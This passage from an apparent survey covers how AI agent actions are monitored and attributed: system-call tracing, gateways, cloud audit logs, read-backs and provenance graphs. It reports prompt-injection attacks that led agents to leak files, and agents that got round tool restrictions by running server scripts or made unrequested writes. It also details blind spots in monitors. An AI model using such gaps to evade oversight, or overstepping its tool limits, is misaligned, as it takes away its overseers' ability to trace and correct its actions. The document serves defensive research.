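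Simple rules can catch actions that are suspicious whatever the task. Bühler and colleagues wrote rules for a few such actions, including reading credentials and contacting unapproved servers, and gave agents instructions containing hidden attacks. The rules detected 14 of the 18 attacks the agents carried out and raised no false alarms in 25 harmless runs. The four misses were all the same attack, a configuration change inside the project that does harm only later. The rules permitted it because changing project files is normal work.

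King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured the two sides of the gap on 4,047 agent sessions, each with a transcript and a system-call trace. Ten detectors tried to separate attacks from other sessions. Their scores give the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random non-attack, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The averages for three types of attack were:

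| Attack | Transcript and tool descriptions | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking data silently through a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Planting a reference in retrieved text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The first attack never appears in the transcript, and the second works entirely through text and leaves no distinctive system calls. Neither record alone is good enough for detecting the third. The comparison is somewhat biased towards system calls, because an attack counted only if the researchers' sensors confirmed it, and for about half of the attack designs that confirmation came from system calls alone.

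System calls are also hard to interpret without context. The median harmless session and the median attack each started seven programs. The default rules of Falco, a widely used security monitor for servers, scored only 0.57, probably because much of the behavior that is unusual on a server is routine for a coding agent.

### AgentSight: joining model traffic to system events

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to close the gap by recording both sides from outside the agent. An agent's exchanges with its model are encrypted in transit, so intercepting them on the network would yield nothing readable. AgentSight instead attaches uprobes to the encryption and decryption functions in common libraries such as OpenSSL. It copies the prompt just before encryption and the response just after decryption, and reassembles responses that arrive in pieces.

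Other eBPF programs record process starts, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel follows each new process from its parent and passes on only the events of the agent and its descendants. AgentSight then uses three signals to link a model response to events:

- **Process lineage:** the agent or one of its descendants caused the event.
- **Time:** the event happened within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response.
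- **Matching text:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the event.

In the shop's run, matching text would link A's response to the start of `make test`, but not to the rewritten settings file, because the model never mentioned that path. Timing probably wouldn't link them either, because a test suite soon runs past half a second. That link would depend on process lineage.

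A second language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, then reads the combined trace and returns an explanation and a confidence score. Zheng and colleagues describe three cases. In the first, an agent had to build a software project whose documentation led to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction and sent an outside server a system file that lists user accounts. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the task.

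In the second case, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, six Claude Code subagents worked on one project. The trace, which had 3,153 events after merging, showed agents waiting for each other and retrying because they were competing for locked files. Such a conflict would be hard to see in any single agent's log.

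The demonstrations include only one example of each problem. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the second model would flag an ordinary test run that happens to read a key.

The cost is easier to assess, because Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, measured AgentSight again on another machine with similar tasks:

| Added running time | Zheng and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
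|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling software | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Both sets average 2.9%, but the close match is probably luck, because each figure comes from three or five runs and agents vary a lot from run to run. In AgentSpy's timing tests, the standard deviation for a single task ranged from 7% to 85% of the median. It is safer to conclude only that the slowdown on work like this is a few percent at most.

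Bao and colleagues also point out a limit in AgentSight's design: it follows the agent's own process tree, so it doesn't record what an unrelated program does to a file that the agent wrote. If the program acts hours later, the time window can't connect its actions to the agent either.

### Agent-Warden: following influence through files

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, deal with this case by letting files carry the connection. Agent-Warden marks the processes of the monitored agents and passes the mark on according to four rules:

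| Event | The mark passes |
|---|---|
| A process starts another | from parent to child |
| A process writes to a file | from process to file |
| A process reads a file | from file to process |
| A process ends | from child to parent |

All four rules perform the same calculation. Let $m_x$ be 1 if $x$ has the mark and 0 if not. When an event passes influence from $x$ to $y$,

$$m_y \leftarrow m_y \lor m_x,$$

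so $y$ has the mark afterwards if either of them had it before. Agent-Warden applies the reading and writing rules only after an operation has succeeded and transferred some data. A renamed file keeps its mark.

Each event also becomes a link in a *provenance graph*, which shows which processes started other processes and which files each process read or wrote. In the shop's run, the graph would be more useful than the mark, because A and B would both have the mark from the start. The graph would contain a path from the command that wrote `refunds.csv`, through the file, to the process that read it for B. If an accounting program read the file that night, the graph would include that program too, even though no agent had started it.

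The researchers tested the rules on a prepared chain of events. A script started by an agent wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an independent program then read the file and wrote to a log. The researchers ran the chain 30 times for each combination of Agent-Warden's two ways of storing marks and two kinds of processor. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs. Langfuse, a tool that logs what an agent application reports about itself, recorded the application's steps but not the independent program's. The chain was designed to trigger each rule, so the result shows that the rules work consistently but doesn't measure how many false links they would create on a busy machine.

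Agent-Warden added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time of a workload that repeatedly started programs and read, wrote and renamed files. The 0.2% figure is well within the variation between runs.

False links are likely because the rules record possible influence without checking whether any data was used. For example, a parent process receives the mark when its child ends, even if the parent doesn't use the child's output. Cui and colleagues list other limits. Agent-Warden covers ordinary file operations but not every way in which programs access files or exchange data, and it doesn't track network connections. The marks are held in memory, so they disappear at a restart and sometimes when memory runs short. Agent-Warden also doesn't take prompts into account, so it doesn't close the semantic gap.

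Bao and colleagues' system, AgentLoupe, combines the two approaches by giving each exchange with the model its own label and passing that label through processes, files and connections. It increased running time by 4.5% to 8.0% in their tests. They haven't yet measured how often it attaches a label wrongly or misses a link.

### Event volume, lost events and missing contents

King and colleagues recorded only 15 kinds of system call, in sessions usually limited to three minutes, and still collected about 3,500 events per session. Large logs are a problem even when recording tool calls instead of system calls. In a test that drew on five months of Codex logs, *AgentTracer* had to find attacks among roughly 3,000 times as many unrelated calls.

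Recorders therefore leave out some events. Bühler and colleagues drop frequent calls that don't name a file, a program or a server. Most of these calls operate on a file that an earlier call opened, so the log still shows that the script opened the settings file for writing. It doesn't show whether the script then wrote to the file once, twenty times or not at all, and finding out may require a file diff.

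Other events are lost by accident. *Ellipsis* (2022) describes how this happens in Linux Audit, the kernel's older logging system, which puts records in a buffer for a separate program to collect. The buffer overflows and events are lost if system calls arrive faster than the program can empty it. Some tracing tools silently overwrite the oldest records instead. *WOOTdroid* (2026), which presents a tracing system for Android, points out that one missing connection is enough to break the chain between a suspicious download and its destination.

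Test suites can start hundreds of programs in a few seconds, which can fill a recorder's buffer and cause it to drop events. A recorder should at least count what it drops, because otherwise a monitor can't distinguish a lost event from one that never happened. AgentLoupe, for example, flags model traffic that it captured only in part.

The events that remain usually lack the data that was read or written. A typical record of a write contains the process, the file and the number of bytes, and according to Houssel and colleagues, security recorders rarely keep the contents. The shop monitor's record would show that A's command wrote a short file called `refunds.csv`, but not that the file contained the figure 350. The temporary file's contents would be lost, because no later snapshot includes that file.

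King and colleagues recorded up to the first 256 bytes of each piece of data. That would be enough for a list of three refunds but not for a list of thirty. Recording data this way can also put secrets in the log. Their sample trace includes the first characters of a fake credentials file made for the experiment. In the shop's run, the same setting would record the wrong refund and the beginning of the private key.

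## Observing effects on outside services

When B pays a refund, the payment service records it in its own database, on a machine that neither the shop nor its agents control. On B's machine, a program opens a connection, sends a few hundred bytes and waits for an answer. A kernel record shows which server the program contacted and how much data it sent, but encryption hides the refund amount and the customer. A file snapshot shows nothing about the refund. Sending an email or changing a cloud account leaves equally little evidence on B's machine.

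The transcript may contain the agent's request to an outside service and the reply, but only if the agent made the request in a tool call and the reply arrived. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes the tool layer as the boundary where a model's plan becomes an externally visible action. A monitor can find out what happened beyond that boundary by using a gateway that forwards all requests, the service's own audit log, or a *read-back*, which queries the service's state afterwards.

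### A gateway on the way out

A gateway is a program that passes agents' requests on to outside services. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) recommends a gateway that agents can't easily avoid. The agent runs in a container that can connect only to the platform the agent works with. The gateway is a local proxy that holds the credential, such as a password or access key, and attaches it to each outgoing request. The agent never has the credential, so the service would reject a request that bypassed the proxy. The proxy can log every request and refuse those that aren't on an approved list.

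Filtering shell commands would achieve much less. Bechard and colleagues found that `curl` commands, which send web requests, made up 97.3% of the tool calls by an agent working on ServiceNow, a platform for managing IT services. A filter that permits `curl` permits almost everything the platform can do, and an agent can get around a ban on `curl` with a short script, as it can with `rm`. The proxy is still a proposal, and in the researchers' own harness the agent can read the credential.

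The shop would run the gateway itself and could read its log immediately. For each request, the log can include the time, the address, the contents and the reply, or the absence of one. It can also be more detailed than the transcript, because one shell command can update dozens of records in a loop and the gateway would log each update separately. The log is stronger evidence than the agent's own account, since the agent doesn't write it.

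A gateway misses requests that take another route, for example if an agent finds a second credential in a file and has another way onto the network. It also can't record what the service does with a request, as two cases from Bechard and colleagues show. In the first, an agent asked ServiceNow to let it act as another user. The platform returned the standard code for success, but the switch never took effect because it depended on browser cookies that the agent didn't have. In the second, which happened on 12 tasks, an agent restricted to a fixed list of tools couldn't reach the data it was looking for, so it created a script on the ServiceNow server and ran it there. A gateway would log the request that created the script, but the script then worked inside the platform with all the credential's privileges.

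### What the services log

An outside service can log the requests it receives, including those that bypass the gateway. The provider decides what the log can contain and lets the customer switch on optional parts. The defaults matter because a customer usually can't recover events the service didn't log at the time.

Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, has a logging service called CloudTrail, which separates *management events* from *data events*. Management events are changes to how the account is set up, such as a new permission. Data events are operations on the contents, such as reading, storing or deleting a file, running a function or publishing a message. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail doesn't log data events by default and charges extra for them. The default log would therefore show that an agent changed who may read a folder of invoices, but not that it deleted every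 invoice in the folder. Calls through AWS's own gateway for agents are also data events, so customers have to turn on logging for them.

Google Cloud makes a similar distinction. Its Admin Activity logs are always on, and customers can't disable them. Its Data Access logs record when users read, create or change data. The *Cloud Audit Logs overview* explains that these are off by default, except for BigQuery, Google Cloud's data analysis service, because they can be very large. Google Cloud generates no audit logs for resources that anyone can open without logging in.

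A log may not keep the full contents of a request or its reply. A CloudTrail record includes the requested action, its parameters, and the requester's identity and network address. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* specifies that the record includes the reply only for actions that change something. The reply field is empty for a read, so a monitor can learn that someone fetched a customer file but not what was in it. CloudTrail also omits parameters that exceed 100 KB, unless the customer has chosen a type of storage with a higher limit.

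Payment services tend to keep more, because developers need the details to find faults. Stripe, a payment company, logs the parameters of each call and the response. Customers can view these logs for 31 days if the request only read data, and for 15 months if it did something else, such as issue a refund. Mollie, another payment company, keeps detailed logs for 4 days and metadata for 30 days, according to its *What are Request Logs?* A monitor that checked Mollie's logs once a week would miss the details of some payments.

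Service logs also arrive late. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay of about five minutes after a call, which AWS doesn't guarantee. The events in a file are in no particular order, so a monitor must sort them by time to reconstruct a sequence. Google's *Data retention and lag times* lists a delay of a couple of minutes for Gmail, but tens of minutes and sometimes a couple of hours for Calendar. In rare cases an event may never appear. Monitoring programs also only recently gained general access to some of these logs. Google added Gmail events to the API for fetching its logs in September 2025, according to its *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025).

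With delays like these, a monitor that relies on the service's log will usually detect a bad payment or email only after it has gone out. A gateway can hold back requests, so it is the better place to prevent bad payments and emails.

### Reading the state back

In a read-back, the shop queries the service for its current state, for example by listing all refunds paid today. The shop can run the query at any time with a read-only credential. The result includes changes made by any route, including those made by a script inside the service. But like a file snapshot, it doesn't show who made a change, who read something, or what existed only between two queries. The shop also can't query a stranger's mailbox to find out whether an email arrived.

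Test environments for agents show why a success message is a poor substitute for this query. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) audited 34 simulated tools in four benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing agents. For three of the benchmarks, their checker took a state diff around each tool call and compared it with the tool's description. For the fourth, MedAgentBench, they read the code by hand.

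MedAgentBench simulates a hospital's patient records. An agent can read the records, but its write requests never reach them. The harness checks that each request is well formed and reports that it was "accepted and executed successfully". Of the benchmark's 300 tasks, 150 call for an action. In all 150, the grader judges the write from the transcript and never reads it back from the records, though in 90 of them it looks at the live records for other purposes.

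Published success rates on these action tasks range from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models. They measure whether an agent sent the right request, not whether any patient's record changed. The paper that introduced MedAgentBench disclosed this simplification. Bellibatlu and colleagues object that nothing the agent reads mentions it and that the grader then treats the false success message as evidence, but they don't object to the simplification itself.

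The checker found smaller mismatches elsewhere. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for testing agents' security, a car rental tool leaves the return time out of the stored booking but includes it in the confirmation message. A calendar tool's description says that a cancelled event will no longer appear, but the event stays in the listings. At least 5 of AgentDojo's 25 state-changing tools behave differently from their descriptions.

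Reading the state back helps only if the check covers everything that matters. In tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a tool adds mobile data to a phone line. Its description requires the line to be active, but that check had been commented out in the code. In 1,120 test runs built to show the problem, an agent topped up a suspended line. The benchmark's grader inspects the stored state, but it checked for the added data and ignored the line's status, so it gave every run full marks. After the tool was repaired to refuse the top-up, the same grader failed every run because the data was missing.

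An unchanged state doesn't prove that a tool failed, either. The checker wrongly flagged an airline tool after requesting the same number of bags that the reservation already had. It also missed most of the defects the researchers planted to test it. They had chosen two of the four benchmarks because they already knew of defects there, so the findings don't show how common such defects are. Real services may well be more reliable than simulated ones, but ServiceNow's response to the attempt to act as another user is a reason to check real services too.

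### What requests show and a state diff does not

Bechard and colleagues' scoring had a similar gap. They tested agents with four models on 729 tasks across ServiceNow, the software development platform GitLab and the business administration system ERPNext. *Terminal agents* wrote their own commands, while *tool-use agents* chose from a fixed list of tools. The scoring checked that the requested result existed at the end, so an agent that also created a second record or changed something unrelated could still pass.

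To look for such changes, the researchers went through every state-changing request in 2,911 terminal and 2,914 tool-use trajectories, each the record of one run:

| | Terminal agents | Tool-use agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one write | 73.0% | 47.4% |
| Writes per task | 3.30 | 1.23 |
| Tasks with repeated writes to one address | 61.8% | 20.2% |
| Attempted writes that the platform refused | 31% | 2% |
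| Unrequested writes on information-only tasks | 9 of 465 | 2 of 466 |
| Duplicate records where the task asked for one | 2 of 200 | None |

The terminal agents made many writes, mostly by retrying after a refusal. Some tasks asked only for information, so any write on them was unrequested. In the clearest case, the task was to read an access token for a news feed on GitLab, but agents running three of the four models tried to replace the token instead.

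Bechard and colleagues specify that this audit covers what each agent requested and what the platform returned, but not the platform's final state. Because it includes requests, it shows failed attempts, which don't change the stored data. A monitor that compared only the state before and after would miss a third of the terminal agents' writes, as well as an attempt to replace a token, which the platform refused.

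A state diff shows changes that don't appear in any request. On many business platforms, changing one record triggers rules that update others. The diff would include all of these updates, whereas the request log would have only the first. The researchers note that their tasks couldn't produce such cascades, and that measuring unintended changes properly would require checking that nothing else in the final state has changed.

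The method couldn't be applied to agents that work through a browser, because a click that submits a form looks the same in the trace as a click that opens a menu. A monitor for those agents would need to see the browser's network requests or the resulting state.

The low rates of unrequested writes are encouraging, but they come from short tasks on a single platform, and nobody was trying to mislead the agents. Two duplicates are also too few to estimate a rate. In one of them, the agent created two problem reports, PRB0040003 and PRB0040004, when the task called for one. It still passed because the scoring required only that a matching report exist.

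### How one refund becomes two

The shop's duplicate refund can arise even if every program works as designed:

1. B's payment program sends a request to refund 50 euros.
2. The payment service pays the 50 euros and records the refund.
3. The connection drops before the reply reaches B's machine.
4. The program stops waiting and reports a timeout.
5. B repeats the call.
6. The service receives what looks like a new request, pays another 50 euros and replies that it succeeded.

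At step 4, B can't tell whether the customer has the money, because the timeout would look the same if the first request had never arrived. The refund exists from step 2 onwards, but B's side has no record of it.

If a program records a payment before sending the request, it may record one that never happens, but if it waits for the reply, it may miss a payment that went through. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls this "the interval that cannot be closed" and recommends saving the intended operation under an identifier before sending anything, then using the same identifier for every retry. The service can then return the earlier result instead of acting again. If it doesn't support this, someone has to reconcile the program's records with the service's.

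Payment services implement this with an *idempotency key*, a string that the client chooses and sends with the request. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes a procedure that works roughly like this:

```
on receiving a request with (key, parameters):
    if the key is new:
        carry out the request
        store the parameters and the reply under the key
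        return the reply
    if the first request is still running:
        return "conflict"
    if the parameters differ from the stored ones:
        return "error"
    return the stored reply
```

If both of B's requests had carried the same key, the service would have answered the second with the stored reply to the first, and the customer would have received 50 euros only once. Stripe marks such an answer as a replay, so a gateway that logs replies could distinguish it from a new refund. The service also compares the parameters of requests that share a key, so if someone had corrected the 350-euro refund to 35 and resent it under the old key, the service would have returned an error instead of making another payment.

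An idempotency key is different from a *request identifier*, which the service assigns to each request it receives. A retry therefore gets its own identifier. Request identifiers can't prevent a duplicate, but they help to expose one, because a monitor can find two successful requests for the same customer and amount in the service's log. B never received the first request's identifier because it would have come with the lost reply.

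Agents can easily defeat this protection. Stripe's programming libraries can generate a key and reuse it when they retry automatically, but B repeated the whole tool call, which would normally start a new operation with a new key. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises applications that retry across separate calls to create the key themselves and save it. For the shop, it is probably safest if the harness or gateway derives the key from the refund's order number, so that the model doesn't have to reproduce it. The same key would also stop a second agent from paying the refund again. A key based only on the customer and the amount could block a separate 50-euro refund that the customer is also owed.

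Keys also expire. In the version of Stripe's interface described here, Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and a retry after that can trigger a new payment. Some services protect refunds for longer. For example, Clearpay's *Idempotent requests* exempts refunds from its 24-hour limit.

A retry also doesn't always show whether the first attempt worked. Stripe stores error replies as well as successful ones, so if the first attempt ended in a server error, a retry with the same key returns the same error, even though the refund may have gone through. Stripe tells developers to treat the outcome as unknown and to look up the refund, inspect the request log and check the notifications Stripe sends when something changes.

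In the shop's run, B sent no shared key. A monitor would find the following:

| Where it looks | What it finds | What it can't tell from this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway log | Two requests for 50 euros, the first without a reply | Whether the service carried out the first |
| Service's request log | Two successful requests with different identifiers | Whether the second was a retry or a separate refund |
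| Read-back of all refunds | Two refunds of 50 euros to one customer | Which call produced each, and whether both were due |

Which errors a read-back catches depends on what the monitor checks. If it checks only whether the customer has received a 50-euro refund, the duplicate goes unnoticed, just as the second problem report did. If it adds up all the refunds, it can compare the total of 470 euros with the 105 the shop owed. That comparison would also reveal the 350-euro refund, which otherwise looks normal in all three places because the service received a valid request and carried it out once.

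## Tracing a change to the agent that caused it

The gateway's log and the payment service's log both show that B made the 350-euro payment. But B paid the amount listed in `refunds.csv`, which A had written. To trace the payment back to A, a monitor has to establish that A wrote the file, that B read it, and that B would have paid a different amount if the figure had been right.

### Why agents look alike in the logs

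Logs usually identify people by their accounts, but agents in a hierarchy often share an account. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of coding harnesses including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, tested whether subagents have fewer permissions than the agents that start them. In all 45 runs, the subagent had the same ability as its parent to write outside the workspace. A monitor therefore can't rule out either agent for lacking permission to make the change.

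Credentials don't separate them any better. Under every harness in the study, a process could read the environment variables of another process run by the same user. Programs often keep passwords and access keys there, so a request that carries A's key may have come from B.

An outside service may not be able to tell an agent from a person. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), an agent that uses a person's credential looks the same as that person in every downstream log. Surapani and colleagues describe how delegation makes this worse. The orchestrator shortens the user's task and gives part of it to a subagent. The subagent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the program running the subagent but not the user. The service has authenticated the call, but nothing connects the call to what the user authorized.

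The sender of a message can also be uncertain. When a subagent's report contained a forged sender label, Claude Code rewrote the label and Gemini CLI wrapped the report so that the forgery couldn't pass as real. Codex CLI inserted the report unchanged below a plain-text label, so the recipient couldn't distinguish the forged line from a genuine one.

Shared folders add another difficulty because one agent's file can serve as another agent's instructions. B's task was to pay the refunds listed in `refunds.csv`, so anyone who edited that file changed B's instructions without sending B a message.

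### Writing, reading and influence

It takes different evidence to establish who wrote a file, who read it and whose later action it influenced. Wang and colleagues' survey distinguishes links that the harness or runtime records during a run, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent itself declares. A harness can record writes and reads, but influence usually has to be inferred because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. For example, a log can show that a subagent produced a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it. The agent's own declaration isn't conclusive either, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a stored note it never mentions.

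A monitor can test influence by replaying part of the run. It would start B again from the point just before it read the list, sometimes with the original file and sometimes with 35 in place of 350. If $a$ is the 350-euro payment, the effect of the file is

$$\Delta = P(a \mid \text{original file}) - P(a \mid \text{corrected file}).$$

If B pays 350 euros in every replay with the original file and never with the corrected one, $\Delta$ is 1. A value near 0 would suggest that B got the figure from somewhere else, perhaps from the orchestrator's message.

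*Agent libOS* (2026) cites a tool called AttriGuard that uses replays to test whether a tool call follows from the user's intent or from untrusted text. Agent libOS records only explicit links between events and does not identify causes. Replays take more work than recording links. Models don't always act the same way twice, so each suspected input needs several runs, and the shop would have to replace the payment service with a simulation to avoid paying more refunds. The shop would probably reserve replays for a few serious errors and rely on recorded writes and reads for everything else.

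### Identities and process ancestry

The most direct way to trace a change to an agent is to give every agent its own identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish individual instances, not just agent types or models. A and B may well run the same model with the same general instructions, so a log entry that reads "coding agent" would not show which of them made the change.

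On a single machine, the shop could give each agent its own user account. A new file's owner would then show which agent created it, though not who edited it later, and kernel records would include the account that made each write. Ordinary permissions would also stop one agent's processes from reading another's environment variables. The drawback is mostly administrative work, because someone has to create and remove accounts and decide which folders the agents may still share.

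Changes made by short-lived subagents are harder to trace. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, argues that SPIFFE, an identity system for servers, needs dedicated infrastructure and issues certificates too slowly for agents created for one task. In Prakash's scheme, a temporary subagent's public key serves as its name, so no one has to look it up in a registry.

Process tracing can also link a change to an agent, because a recorder can follow each process back to the program that started it. King and colleagues put each agent session in its own container and traced every process descended from the container's first one. In a stress test with several concurrent sessions, no event ended up in the wrong session's log. This result follows from the containers' design, so it should hold for other workloads, but it doesn't cover agents started outside a container, background services that were already running,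 or agents built into desktop applications.

The method also identifies the session but not the subagent. All agents in one of Anthropic's hosted sessions share a sandbox, so the method would group A's and B's events together. To tell them apart, the shop would need a container for each agent, or a harness that labels every command with the agent that requested it.

Ancestry can also change while a program is running. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Claude Code's tool for stopping a background task reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running and became a child of init, the system's first process. A monitor that looked up the parent then would find init, so it has to record the parent when the process starts. Agent-Warden has a related fault. Cui and colleagues warn that when a process whose parent has changed ends, its mark may pass to a system process instead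 of the process that originally started it.

Tracing adds little overhead, as Agent-Warden showed. Separate containers are more work in practice, because the agents lose their shared folder and someone has to arrange how they exchange files.

### Separate workspaces and versioned files

*MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mathematical research in which each subagent can write only to its own folder, although it may read the material it needs from earlier steps. A file reaches another subagent only after it passes validation and the orchestrator approves it. File permissions enforce the separation, so every version of a file remains traceable to its author.

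In the shop, `refunds.csv` would stay in A's folder until the orchestrator passed it to B, which would leave a record of who wrote the file and who was meant to read it. The test script would have had A's permissions, so it couldn't have rewritten the settings file. The wrong amount could still get through, because Cao and colleagues' orchestrator forwards files without inspecting their contents. To catch it, a validator would have to compare the refund list with the shop's orders.

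Separation can be expensive when agents' work overlaps, as it did in the programming tests by Liu and colleagues. The table shows the share of all tests passed with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and how much money and time each percentage point took:

| Arrangement | Tests passed | Dollars per point | Minutes per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20.7% | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| Private copies, merged at the end | 24.6% | 8.6 | 20.9 |
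| Shared folder with STORM's version checks | 46.2% | 6.3 | 16.8 |

On a second benchmark, which asks agents to write the code behind research papers, agents scored 72.7 with private copies and 74.1 with STORM. How much agents lose by working separately seems to depend on how much the parts of the task interact. The shop's agents exchange one file once, so they would lose little.

A monitor can use version numbers to identify which agents wrote and read a file, without separating the agents. STORM already tracks which version of each file an agent has read. If it also logs which agent made each write, a monitor can look up who produced version 3 of a file and who had read it. Git's history would be less useful because only STORM's manager commits changes. The programmer agents put their names in comments beside their code, but other agents can edit those comments.

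STORM's records are complete only because its programmers must use a single editing tool to access the workspace. A wrote the refund list with a shell command, which would have bypassed STORM's version counter. Keeping the records complete would require either routing such commands through a controlled filesystem or removing access to the shell.

### Identifiers passed down with each delegation

File versions don't help an outside service decide which agent sent a request. For that, the request itself has to carry the agent's identity, usually in a *token*, a signed piece of data that a program presents with its request. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) uses a standard called RFC 8693, under which an agent exchanges the user's token for a new one that identifies both the user and the agent. Each further delegation adds a level. If the orchestrator passed the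 refund task to B, the relevant part of B's token would look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "shop-owner",
  "act": {
    "sub": "subagent-B",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

`sub` is the person on whose behalf the agents act. The outer `act` is the agent now making the request, and the inner one is the agent that delegated to it. A gateway that logs this token with the 350-euro payment records the chain of delegation even if the payment service accepts only the shop's own key.

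In Prakash's scheme, agents extend the token themselves. The person or system that starts the task signs a first block with the permitted actions, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block that identifies the recipient and the purpose. This block can narrow the permissions but not widen them. At the end, the agent that did the work can add a hash of the result and the cost.

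Prakash presents this partly as a remedy for token exchange, which he says leaves no record of the original chain. But *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that the standard's nested `act` claims do record who acted for whom. The more important difference is that recording a chain of delegation doesn't limit what the agents in it can do. B's token could list every agent correctly and still allow a payment of 350 euros.

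The tokens add very little overhead. Each delegation in Prakash's scheme added 340 to 380 bytes, and in a test with several agents the checks took 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. Adoption is a bigger obstacle, because every service or gateway has to check the tokens. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections, which found that none required authentication. The protocol has since gained an optional authorization system.

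Tokens also need protection from the other agents. If A and B run under the same account and keep their tokens in environment variables, either can read the other's token.

### Joining each read to an earlier write

Once every event carries an agent's identity, a monitor can work out how files connected the agents. The basic method links each read to the latest earlier write to the same file by another agent. For a read $r$ of file $f_r$ by agent $a_r$ at time $t_r$, it selects

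$$w^*(r) = \underset{w \,:\, f_w = f_r,\; a_w \neq a_r,\; t_w < t_r}{\arg\max}\; t_w.$$

A program can do this in one pass through the log:

```
latest = empty table      # latest[path][agent] is that agent's last write

for each successful event, in order of time:
    if event is a write:
        latest[event.path][event.agent] = event
    else if event is a rename:
        move latest[event.old_path] to latest[event.new_path]
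    else if event is a read:
        others = writes in latest[event.path]
                 by agents other than event.agent
        if others is empty:
            report "no known writer"
        else:
            link the most recent write in others to event
```

In the shop's run, the program stores A's write to `refunds.csv` and links it to B's read. This works only if the log includes the write. A wrote the file with a shell command, so a program that looked only for calls to the editing tool would report "no known writer".

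A missing write can also produce a wrong link. Suppose the orchestrator had created an empty `refunds.csv` with the editing tool before A filled it in from the shell. The program would miss A's write and link B's read to the orchestrator. Inaccurate timestamps in the logs cause similar errors. So do two names for the same file, unless the program first converts every path to a standard form.

Even with a complete log, the latest writer may not have written the part that matters. If A enters the amounts and another agent then corrects a customer's name, the method links B's read to the agent that corrected the name. And if B replaces the whole list before reading it again, the method still links that read to A, because it ignores B's own writes. Saving a hash or version number with each event helps catch this second error, since it shows whether B read the contents A wrote. To find who wrote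 a particular line, the monitor has to compare successive versions.

### The graph for refunds.csv

The linked events form a provenance graph. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, define a set of labelled links for the memory that agents share, including `written_by`, `read_by`, `derived_from` and `used_for_action`. With the same labels, the core of the graph for the refund list is:

```
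refunds.csv, version 1   written_by        subagent A
refunds.csv, version 1   read_by           subagent B
refunds.csv, version 1   used_for_action   refund of 20 euros
refunds.csv, version 1   used_for_action   refund of 350 euros
refunds.csv, version 1   used_for_action   refund of 50 euros
```

A monitor can record the first two links directly. It has to infer the other three, for example from the same customers and amounts appearing in both the file and B's payment calls. A replay would give stronger evidence.

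The list above doesn't include the repeated 50-euro refund, although B also paid it after reading the file. The file contains that refund only once, and B paid it again after a timeout, so the graph should link the second payment to B's repeated call. The shop overpaid by 365 euros in total, of which 315 came from A's figure and 50 from B's retry.

The graph may also need to extend back to A's sources. If A copied 350 from a faulty order record, a `derived_from` link should lead to that record, and whoever wrote the record made the mistake. If the order record contains 35, the error arose in A's work.

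Graphs of this kind grow quickly. *HADES* (2024), which presents a system for detecting attacks on company networks, describes a problem called *dependency explosion*. When a process runs for a long time, a recorder designed not to miss any causes treats each input as a possible cause of every later output. If B reads 12 files and then makes four payment calls, the recorder adds 48 possible links, most of them false.

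Security researchers reduce the number of possible links by dividing a long-running process into smaller units of work. Dividing an agent's run into turns would be riskier, because what agent B has read usually stays in its conversation and can influence a payment many turns later. Matching the contents of files and calls is a safer way to rule out links, but it misses influence that leaves no matching text.

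The longer paths are useful because information often changes form as agents pass it on. In one of MAP-Graph's examples, an agent stores a note based on a poisoned source, and someone later summarizes the note. The graph keeps the path back to the source even if the summary doesn't mention it, so MAP-Graph can block a high-risk action that relies on the summary. MAP-Graph chose exactly the right response in 72.7% of 2,700 synthetic test tasks. The benchmark supplied each source's owner and trustworthiness, so the test doesn't show how well a monitor could reconstruct them from ordinary logs.

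### Transect's map of a research run

Pilditch and colleagues used Transect to apply a read-write join to the research run in which an orchestrator launched subagents 79 times. The orchestrator, running Claude Opus 4.7, made 554 tool calls of its own. The research question came from an unpublished paper by human authors. A person helped with practical problems such as permissions but didn't direct the research.

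The 922 records of one session reading another's file involved 131 sessions. There were more sessions than subagents because the harness also logged scheduled tasks, the main conversation and a chat with the operator as separate sessions. A monitor that looked only for exchanges between subagents would have found 346 of these records and missed the other 576.

Each record identifies a writer and a reader. Transect links the first qualifying read to that writer's most recent write before it. Its timeline follows the order of log entries, so it doesn't show how much time passed between the write and the read or whether the agents were working at the same time.

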